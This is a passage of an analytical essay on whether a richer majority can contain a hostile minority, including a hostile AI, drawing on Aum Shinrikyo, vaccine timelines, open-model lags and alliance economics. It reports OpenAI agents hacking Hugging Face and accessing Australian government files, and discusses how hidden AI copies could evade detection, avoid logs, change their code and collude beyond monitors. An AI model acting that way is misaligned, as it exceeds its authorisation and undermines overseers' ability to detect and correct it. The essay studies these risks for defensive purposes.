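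Bleek describes Aum's biological weapons programme as the most extensive known of any non-state group in *CNS Issue Brief*. The sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. That year it tried to spread botulinum toxin near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American bases, but its product was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

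The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999).

Japan failed at a different step each time. In 1993 residents complained about a smell from an attack, but such complaints are common and nobody recognised the cause. In June 1994 Aum used sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. That attack was obvious, but for months the police suspected a local man whose own wife was among the victims. By November police chemists had found sarin residues in soil near one of Aum's sites, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day 1995. The police finally planned a raid for 22 March, but Aum's leaders expected it and attacked the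 underground two days earlier.

More money would probably not have helped much. Japanese law gave religious organisations strong protection, and the police were wary of appearing to persecute one. Even after the arrests, outsiders knew little about the biological programme. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, much of what was learned later came from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews with former members, including some on death row.

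Tokyo escaped a biological attack because Aum's scientists were bad at biology. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter the sect, so a more competent and equally persistent group would have had about five years to work. But Aum is famous partly because the police missed it, and few books are written about groups that the police stop early. The case shows that a rich state can overlook a large weapons programme, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

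### How long it took to trace AI agents in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give dates for several of the steps. Both involved OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. In one, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. In the other, an agent gained unauthorised access to Australian government files.

| | Hugging Face | Australian government files |
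|---|---|---|
| The incident | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI had traced it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted those affected | Around 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 21 July | 24 September |

The attack on Hugging Face was detected well before it was traced to its source. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the attack had already been contained and reported to the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, also reports a delay, of about a week. Fuller accounts came later. OpenAI published its own technical report, and the research organisation METR released an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, six weeks after the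 attack ended.

The Australian government did not detect the access. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the access "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent an email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

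The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) confirms that OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports further delays within the government. The agency that received the email took about a day and a half to notice it, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Better sensors would not have shortened any of these delays, because somebody already had the information and had not passed it on. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon said the company would now notify those affected immediately.

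OpenAI is also searching its records for other incidents. Information Age reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day and covers about 50 petabytes of data, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations. Few organisations could pay for a search on this scale, so wealth is an advantage here. But OpenAI can search these records only because it kept them. If a hostile AI ran on computers whose owners kept no logs, no amount of money could buy a similar search.

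Two incidents are too few to give a typical delay. The next delay could be shorter, now that companies and governments have some experience. It could also be much longer, because these agents ran on their developer's own systems, whereas a minority that intended to stay hidden would try to avoid anywhere someone could later read the records.

### A minority with territory and a minority without it

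North Korea has its own territory, so other countries know where to look, and if a missile takes off from there, they know whose it is. Satellites can photograph its roads and launch sites. But outsiders can't put sensors in its laboratories or inspect them without permission, and acting on what they find may require attacking a well-defended country.

If a hostile AI runs on the majority's own computers, the owners can record what their machines do and switch them off without using force. But they have to find the AI among an enormous amount of ordinary activity, and the person whose computer it uses may know nothing about it. Bostrom's tags record what people do, so they would not find the AI unless it relied on human helpers.

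Copying makes a complete search much harder. Suppose a hostile AI has 1,000 copies spread over 100 million computers, and the majority uses a detector with the same error rates as before. The detector will almost certainly find at least one copy, but it will miss ten on average, and the chance that it finds all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If even one surviving copy can spread again, the majority has to search again. The detector also flags about 100,000 harmless computers, and if the majority switches them all off as a precaution, it may shut down its own hospitals and power stations.

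The copies may be nearly identical, which would be a weakness. Once the majority has caught one, it can study that copy and search for the same program, so a second search could be far more accurate than the first. This works less well if the AI can change its own code.

A minority can also combine the two kinds of protection by keeping some of its computers in a country that refuses monitoring. Bostrom compares such a country to one that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it refuses because it values its citizens' privacy. He says that if a pathogen could kill billions, letting even one state stay outside the system would be unacceptable. He therefore pairs surveillance with a global authority strong enough to make every state take part. Creating that authority is a much larger political task than buying the tags, and it would give whoever controlled the authority enormous power.

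A minority that hides has to stay fairly small, which helps the majority in a long contest. It can't use 1% of the world's resources in secret, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and somebody has to pay for it.

Monitoring helps much less against a single cheap attack, which would use only a tiny part of the minority's wealth. The minority could hold the rest openly, through companies that pay their taxes and sell useful products, and hide just one laboratory. The majority might trade with the minority every day and still not know which of the minority's thousand buildings to search.

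## Developing counter-technology in time

If the majority never finds the minority's hidden laboratory, it may first learn of a new weapon when people start dying. Countering the weapon then takes five steps. Doctors or engineers recognise a new kind of attack, scientists design a countermeasure, they test it, factories produce it, and somebody delivers it to the people or machines that need it.

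Money speeds up some of these steps far more than others. A second factory can double the weekly output of doses, and a second team of scientists can try another design while the first is still working. But if a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, spending more won't shorten the wait.

### How long the Covid-19 vaccines took

No new vaccine had ever arrived as quickly as those for Covid-19. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years.

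| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | The first known patients fell ill in early December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 | About six weeks |
| Design | The company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design on 13 January | Two days |
| Test | The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and Pfizer announced the first results from a large trial on 9 November | About eight months |
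| Produce | Companies started making doses before the trials ended and had made about 11 billion by the end of 2021 | Over a year |
| Distribute | Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, and about 58% of the world's people had received a dose by the end of 2021 | Over a year |

The vaccine design took two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. They already knew which protein to use and how to keep it in the right shape. HIV has been much harder. It spread among people for around half a century before doctors noticed AIDS in 1981, and four decades of well-funded research have not produced a vaccine.

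With Covid-19 vaccines, money made the most difference to production. The US government committed about $18 billion to them in 2020, and much of it paid companies to make doses that would have been worthless if the trials had failed. A poorer buyer would have had to wait for the trial results before paying for doses.

Testing was harder to speed up, because a trial can't end until enough volunteers fall ill. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 170 fell ill, 162 of whom had received a placebo. More volunteers would have brought the trial to 170 cases sooner. But each volunteer still needed two doses three weeks apart, and the American regulator then wanted about two months of safety data. Those waits alone add up to nearly twelve weeks.

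Distribution of COVID-19 vaccines was slow even where there was plenty of money. By the end of 2020, the United States had shipped over 12 million doses but given fewer than 3 million of them. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days, and the G7 governments backed the target in 2021. The plan is to do most of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would make and test prototype vaccines for each family of dangerous viruses, so that a new virus would need only a small change to a familiar vaccine and a shorter trial. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimates that a vaccine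 within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million deaths by the end of 2021.

A hundred days could still be far too long. Suppose a pathogen has infected 1,000 people when scientists publish its genome, and the number doubles every three days. About a billion people will have caught it by day 60, before the vaccine exists. If something slows the spread to one doubling every ten days, about a million people will have caught it by day 100, and a vaccine could still save nearly everyone. The target also covers only the time until a vaccine is ready for authorisation and large-scale production, so people would still be waiting for doses after day 100.

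A hostile minority could deliberately make the problem harder by choosing a virus from a family with no prototype vaccine, or by releasing several pathogens at once, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

### Protection against an unknown pathogen

A respirator (a mask that seals against the face and filters the air) works about as well against a new virus as against an old one, and so does anything that cleans the air in a room. The majority can buy both before it knows what the attack will be, so it can skip the recognition, design and testing steps.

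Respirators are also cheap. A reusable rubber half-mask with filters costs around $30, and American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one cuts the airborne contaminants the wearer breathes in at least tenfold. One for every American would cost about $10 billion, and one for everybody in the world about $240 billion, or roughly 0.2% of annual world output. But they have to be on hand when the outbreak starts. In March 2020, American officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health workers might need in a severe pandemic.

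Air cleaners cost more because they need power and new filters. American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor. One $200 cleaner for every 50 square metres would cost $36 billion, and running them all might cost another $18 billion a year, which is less than a third of the yearly cost of the missile shield that the Congressional Budget Office priced.

Far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs but hardly penetrates human skin, may work better than filters. Eadie and colleagues sprayed bacteria into a test room and found that the lamps cut the number of live airborne bacteria by up to 98% (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022). But the lamps cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each, and researchers are still studying the ozone they produce.

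The main weakness of respirators is that people take them off. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and half of all infections happen at home, where nobody wears a mask. If respirators cut the other half tenfold, each person still infects 3 × (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.65 others, and the outbreak grows. If cleaner air also cuts infections at home fourfold, as Vitalik Buterin expects, the number falls to 3 × (0.125 + 0.05), or about 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. With a disease as contagious as measles, with an R0 of 15, each person would still infect about 2.6 others under the same measures. The disease would keep spreading, but more slowly, which would give vaccine makers more time.

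Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is pessimistic about defence against biological attacks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he argues that attackers have an advantage because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He supports work on air purification and faster vaccines, but expects the main protection, for now, to come from denying attackers the means to make a weapon.

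His argument is very strong when applied to vaccines and treatments, which come after the attack. It is weaker when applied to air filters and germicidal lamps that are already running when the pathogen arrives, because nobody has to organise anything in a hurry. But hardly any buildings have them yet, so his argument holds for now. Cleaning the air also does nothing against an attack on crops or water supplies.

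### How long a technological lead lasts

The majority has more researchers and more computing power, so it should usually discover a dangerous technology first. It can then work out a defence while the minority is still trying to build the weapon. This is probably the best argument that superior resources lead to safety.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Hardware and algorithms improve every year, so the cost of training an AI to a given standard keeps falling and poorer developers can eventually afford it. But the richest developers use the same improvements to build more capable AI, so they meet each new danger first and have some time to prepare before it spreads.

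The length of the lead depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, a developer with a 99th of the leader's budget reaches the same standard ln 99 / ln *f* years later. In one example from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training a program to recognise images fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. At that rate, the poorer developer is about three and a half years behind.

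Real leads in AI are much shorter, because a minority doesn't have to train its own model. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these trailed the best closed models, which the public can't download, by an average of four months. Covid-19 vaccines took almost eleven months from genome to authorisation. Even if vaccine makers met the 100-day target, a four-month lead would leave them about three weeks to produce and distribute the doses.

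To get this figure, Epoch AI combined many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

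The estimate leaves out models that companies have not released, so the real lead may be longer. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects also objects that Epoch AI tests models in a simple standard set-up, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

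The figure is also an average over general abilities. It doesn't measure skill at designing pathogens or include the time a group would need to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

Hacking ability has been measured more directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare. It tested the models on simulated networks that nobody was defending, so the results don't show how well the models would do against a company with security staff. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same leading open model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.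 A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If its abilities double every year, a model four months ahead is about 26% better. If they double every month, it is 16 times as good. Buterin described three possibilities in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. If progress comes in one sudden leap, whoever makes it first might take over before anybody else can follow. Faster growth therefore helps the majority only if the majority is ahead.

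A lead in attack technology can also lose its value once the weaker side's weapon is deadly enough. If two AIs can both design a pathogen that would kill most of humanity, it hardly matters whose pathogen is deadlier. The majority benefits only if its better AI is also better at stopping pathogens. Pilz and colleagues think this may be possible in cybersecurity, where an advanced model can find flaws before weaker models exploit them. They warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even superior models can't provide a defence.

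### A real lead in cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and did not release it to the public. It wanted important software fixed before attackers had anything as good. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

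Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, and it knew of fixes for 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

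In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds something suspicious in the data and criticises Anthropic for asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing the details early would help attackers, that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and that it has probably missed some fixes. These explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic concedes that the backlog is a real problem.

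Companies that repaired their own code did better. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations. This should help most where those organisations have staff who can fix the flaws the model finds.

A finished patch can make things worse for people who haven't installed it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone still using the old version. This used to take rare skills, but AI models can now do it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, working on its own, built attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each,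 from fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks he is exaggerating, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. In Project Glasswing, AI sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them, which supports the critic.

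### Whether good AI can stop bad AI

Buterin thinks well-equipped defenders can resist a more advanced attacker. His approach, defensive acceleration, is to speed up the technologies that protect people instead of slowing AI down. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists four kinds of protective technology. One is large-scale physical protection, such as stronger fortifications or satellite internet that keeps working in a war. Another is defence against disease, and the other two protect computers and the information people rely on.

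In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin also imagines more futuristic defences than sensors and lamps, such as microscopic air filters inside the nose and lungs, and an automatic process that turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems. New manufacturing methods would let people make far more of what they need locally, without global supply chains.

If all this existed, designing, producing and distributing a countermeasure might take hours. Somebody would still have to notice the pathogen first, and the pathogens in *AI 2027* spread quietly before they kill. The filters would help even if nobody noticed, so they are the stronger part of his case. A harder objection is that a superintelligence would look for a way to kill people that nobody has prepared for.

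Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme, such as using force to stop anyone from building AGI or relying on a friendly AGI that humans can no longer correct.

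A majority with 99% of the world's resources has a good answer to the worry about resources, provided it lets its AI use them, but it has no such answer to the other worries.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) take a position between Buterin's and Byrnes's. They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, though they call this speculative. They note that a hostile AI can steal money and break into computers, while a defensive AI has to obey the law but may have legal access to funds, staff and official help.

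Barten and Martin mention transmissible vaccines, which would remove part of the advantage that Amodei sees for attackers in biology. Such a vaccine would spread from person to person, as a disease does, so nobody would have to deliver it to everyone. But it would also reach people who had never agreed to it, and Barten and Martin list its legality and acceptance among the uncertainties.

They recommend several layers of defence, so that each catches some of what the others miss. If an attacker has to get past DNA suppliers that check their orders, police monitoring, and clean air in buildings, and each independently stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But layers help only against attacks that have to pass through them. An attacker who can also hack a weapons system will do that instead if the defences there stop only half of all attempts.

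Barten and Martin argue that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and that domain is enough for a takeover. They call this the single domain theorem. It is true almost by definition, but it is hard to find out whether any domain is enough. Buterin has argued that one domain that favours attackers isn't necessarily fatal, because stronger defences elsewhere can make up for it. This holds only if the attacker also has to get past those other defences. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, so several competing AIs could threaten humanity's survival even if researchers had solved alignment.

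Seth Herd, commenting on their essay, is less hopeful because he thinks such defences could work against AGI but not against an AI that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level, so they would add months or years of safety. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, answer this kind of pessimism by arguing that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation. For example, no amount of intelligence will get a virus through a filter fine enough to trap it, though intelligence might help an attacker find the people whose filters are switched off.

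*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to reliably stop an unaligned superintelligence would also stop an obedient one working for a rogue state or for a company that wanted to seize power, which alignment alone can't do.

The prospects are much worse once a hostile AI has already spread. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, studied technical options for stopping one and found that each might fail and would risk heavy costs and serious collateral damage, much of which would fall on the majority itself.

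## How much of its resources the majority commits

The majority could afford most of these defences, but its people also want houses, schools and holidays. Its lead in a contest depends on how much each side commits. If the majority is *R* times as rich as the minority and commits a fraction *a* of its resources, while the minority commits a fraction *b*, the majority's lead is *R* × *a*/*b*.

In Christiano's example, humans have 99 times the AI's resources, but they spend a tenth of what they have on influence over the future, while the AI spends everything. Humans then outspend the AI by 9.9 to 1. If influence is proportional to spending, the AI ends up with about 9% of it instead of 1%. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, an attack at those odds also has about a 9% chance of success.

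A tenth is a lot by peacetime standards. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that the European members of NATO and Canada expect to spend 2.53% of their GDP on defence this year. A majority that spent at this rate against a fully committed minority would lead by only 2.5 to 1, and an attack would succeed about 29% of the time. If the majority spent 43% of its national income, the share the United States reached in the Second World War, it would lead by almost 43 to 1. Raising its spending from 2.53% to 43% would help it as much as becoming 17 times richer.

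### When the minority saves more

A minority that consumes little can also grow faster. Suppose that every unit either side reinvests produces two more within a year, which is far faster than today's economy but keeps the arithmetic simple. The minority reinvests everything, so its resources triple each year. The majority consumes a third of its resources and reinvests the rest, so its resources double. Its lead shrinks by a third every year, from 99 to 1 at the start to 13 to 1 after five years and 1.7 to 1 after ten. The two sides are equal after a little over 11 years (ln 99 / ln 1.5). If the majority is never willing to spend more than a tenth of its resources on stopping the minority, the minority can match that tenth in under six years.

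Christiano thinks caring more about the future gives unaligned AI only a one-time advantage. If humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and then reinvest all of that fund, as the AI does with its own, both funds triple every year and the ratio of human to AI funds stays at 9.9 to 1. Humans lose this lead only if they keep consuming out of the fund. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value, if people would on reflection wish they had cared more about the long term.

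Christiano adds that a majority might regain the advantage by taxing savers. In the growth example, a yearly tax of one third on the minority's holdings would reduce their growth from tripling to doubling and keep the ratio constant. The majority could also restrain anyone who gets ahead by unscrupulous means. These are good answers if the minority's factories are visible and the majority can enforce its laws. They are much weaker against a minority that hides its wealth, and a minority that expects the tax has a reason to attack before it takes effect. The majority also has to target the tax carefully, because a tax on all saving would slow its own growth.

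### Rivals that only want to grow

Some competition leaves everybody worse off. Two countries in an arms race may both wish they were spending less, and they can fix this with an agreement that both trust. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considered a harder case, in which one competitor has an advantage because of what it values and so has no reason to make such an agreement.

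Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy gets an agent to the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would sign a treaty against burning galaxies, because it needs the material, but a locust-like agent would burn the galaxy to move on sooner. It may also like building weapons for their own sake, in which case it would gain nothing from arms control.

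Carlsmith points out that an agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an edge over its rivals, so competition could gradually favour these values even if nobody designs an agent to have them. He lists other possible handicaps for people with good values. They may refuse to lie or steal, avoid methods that cause suffering, spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, or stop to think while a less careful rival goes ahead.

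Whether locusts would win depends on how much speed they gain by wasting resources and how easily others can defend what they already hold. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics of space colonisation. One commenter on the talk thinks defence will probably have the advantage in space, with about 80% probability, so leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Someone counting galaxies might accept that expected loss, but a 20% chance of losing to a hostile minority would be intolerable to anyone trying to contain one.

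Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require preventing or constraining some kinds of competition, at least with locust-like agents. That could mean banning the creation of agents with such values, or limiting military build-up and expansion into space. He finds this frightening, because a power strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or end discovery and growth. A majority would therefore have to give up some freedom in addition to any money it spends.

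### Why members of a coalition underspend

Taxing a fast-growing rival, or stopping a locust, benefits every member of the majority, including those who don't help. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. If one country finds and closes the minority's pathogen laboratory, all the others are safer, but that country can't charge them for it.

The economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out what this does to military spending. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that Big Atlantis values every unit of defence twice as much as Little Atlantis does, and that each unit costs $7 billion. Their values might look like this, in billions of dollars:

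| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Without an ally, Big Atlantis would buy three units and Little Atlantis would buy two. When they become allies, Big Atlantis still wants three. Little Atlantis now gets a third of the benefit from those units without paying for them. A fourth is worth only $2.5 billion to it, so it buys none.

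The alliance also ends up with too little defence. The fourth unit costs $7 billion and is worth $7.5 billion to the two countries together, but neither will buy it alone. If they agreed to split the cost of each unit two to one, Big Atlantis would pay about $4.7 billion for a benefit of $5 billion and Little Atlantis would pay about $2.3 billion for a benefit of $2.5 billion, so both would want it.

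The problem gets worse with more members. Suppose the majority consists of 99 equally rich groups, and a $10 billion monitoring system is worth $1 billion to each. The system is worth $99 billion to the majority as a whole, but no group has a reason to buy it alone.

In practice, allies rarely cut their defence spending to zero. Free defence from its partners makes an ally richer, and it may spend part of the gain on more defence. Its forces can also serve purely national purposes. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that allies who distrust each other may end up with larger forces, because they are partly arming against one another.

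All-out war is an important exception, because countries may then spend everything they can spare on defence, whatever their allies do. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. Olson and Zeckhauser expect no tendency for larger allies to bear a disproportionate share of the burden in such a war, although total spending is still too low because each ally ignores the benefit to the others. A majority facing a hidden minority may not feel that it is at war until after the first attack.

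### What NATO members spend

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on NATO. In 1964 the United States, the largest member, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 allies by the size of their economies and by the share they spent on defence. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. A correlation that high would occur by chance less than one time in 20. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had little to do with NATO.

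Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, object that this kind of test can't distinguish free-riding from ambition. Unlike Denmark, the United States had interests all over the world, so it would have spent a larger share of its resources even if every ally had contributed fairly. Plümper and Neumayer looked instead at how the smaller allies changed their spending between 1956 and 1988 when American or Soviet spending grew. Most responded too weakly, which suggests free-riding, but the smallest allies did not free-ride more than the mid-sized ones. With Portugal left out, countries near the Soviet bloc free-rode less, and those far from Moscow free-rode more.

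This seems a better guide than the 1964 correlation. Later evidence also counts against a simple rule about size. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that rich allies bore a disproportionate share of the defense burden for poor ones between 1999 and 2009, and the first evidence of it in 2010.

By 2026 several small NATO countries were spending the largest shares of their GDP on defence. According to Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026), Lithuania expects to spend 5.33% of its GDP on core defence this year, Estonia 5.1% and Latvia 4.92%. The United States expects to spend 3.17%, Germany 2.69%, Britain 2.56% and France 2.22%. The three Baltic countries border Russia, and Olson and Zeckhauser had acknowledged that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more. Fear seems to have outweighed the temptation to free-ride,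 at least in the countries most at risk. An engineered disease has no front line, so there may be no especially exposed country to take the lead in spending.

Commitment also rises slowly. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and NATO's members agreed that year to commit 2% of GDP to defence. The European members and Canada raised their combined spending from 1.4% of GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025, according to NATO (2026), but Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic were still below 2%. In the growth example, a minority with 1% of the world's resources would have almost caught up in those eleven years.

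Spending has recently grown faster, with NATO's European members and Canada raising theirs by nearly 20% in 2025. That year the allies also promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and the rest for things like protecting infrastructure and networks. ICDS expects Europe and Canada to provide 42.7% of the alliance's spending in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021. Rich democracies can clearly commit much more once a threat is obvious, but they have needed years to do it.

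### The weakest contributor and the best

Adding up what the members spend makes sense only if the protection they get depends on their combined effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it often doesn't. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets the level of protection that the smallest contributor provides, as when each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. Under the best-shot rule, everybody gets the level that the largest contributor provides. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, everybody can use the best one they find.

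Much of containment follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose ten countries screen DNA orders, and nine stop 99% of dangerous ones while the tenth stops 20%. The minority will place its order in the tenth country and succeed 80% of the time. If the nine double their spending and stop 99.5%, its chance of success stays the same. If they instead pay to raise the tenth to 99%, its chance falls to 1%. A majority that tracks only its total spending could easily miss this, because the most useful spending may be a small amount in a country that most of its members rarely think about.

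The two rules also give members different reasons to contribute. A member that cuts back may lower its own protection along with everyone else's when protection depends on the weakest member, but when it depends on the strongest, each member can hope that another will do the work. Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

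This is mildly encouraging for DNA checks and worrying for vaccine research. But members have an incentive to contribute to a weakest-link defence only if they want the protection. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary sees no loss in doing nothing, and one such government is enough to leave a gap in the defence.

### Uniting the majority

A hostile minority may escape these problems. Christiano worries that unaligned AIs could unite more easily than humans can. A thousand copies of one program might all have the same goal, so no copy would gain by leaving the work to the others. A single actor of that kind would pay the $10 billion price of the monitoring system that 99 groups failed to buy if the system were worth $99 billion to it.

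Christiano suggests two remedies, helping humans become as unified as the AIs and keeping the AIs from using their unity. The 99 groups might, for instance, let their own AI systems negotiate and carry out a plan, so that no group could quietly back out later. They might also forbid AI systems to pool resources or make private agreements. The first remedy would require people to trust AI a great deal, and Byrnes doubts that they will. The second requires monitoring that can detect a conspiracy among ordinary messages between machines.

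The majority doesn't need complete unity when its members' efforts add up. If half of the 99 groups contribute nothing and the other half commit a fifth of what they have, the majority still commits almost 10 times as much as a fully committed minority. A few determined members can therefore make up for many idle ones, as the United States did in NATO for decades. In a weakest-link defence, they can't do this unless the idle members let them in to do the work.

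Rivalry inside the majority can also undo commitments that members have already made. Anthropic had pledged to pause developing its AI if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy that contained the pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

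This is a fair description of a weakest-link problem. If Anthropic's competitors would have carried on regardless, a pause would have hurt the company badly with little benefit to the world. But if every leading developer reasons this way, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. The new policy keeps the option of pausing mainly for times when Anthropic is well ahead and a pause would hurt it least. In Carlsmith's terms, this is the more tractable kind of competition, because an agreement that all the companies could verify would leave them all better off.

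### When part of the majority changes sides

These calculations assume that the majority's 99% stays loyal. That is much less certain if AI systems run its factories, laboratories and computer networks, and nobody is sure what those systems want. When such a system defects, the majority loses resources and the minority gains them:
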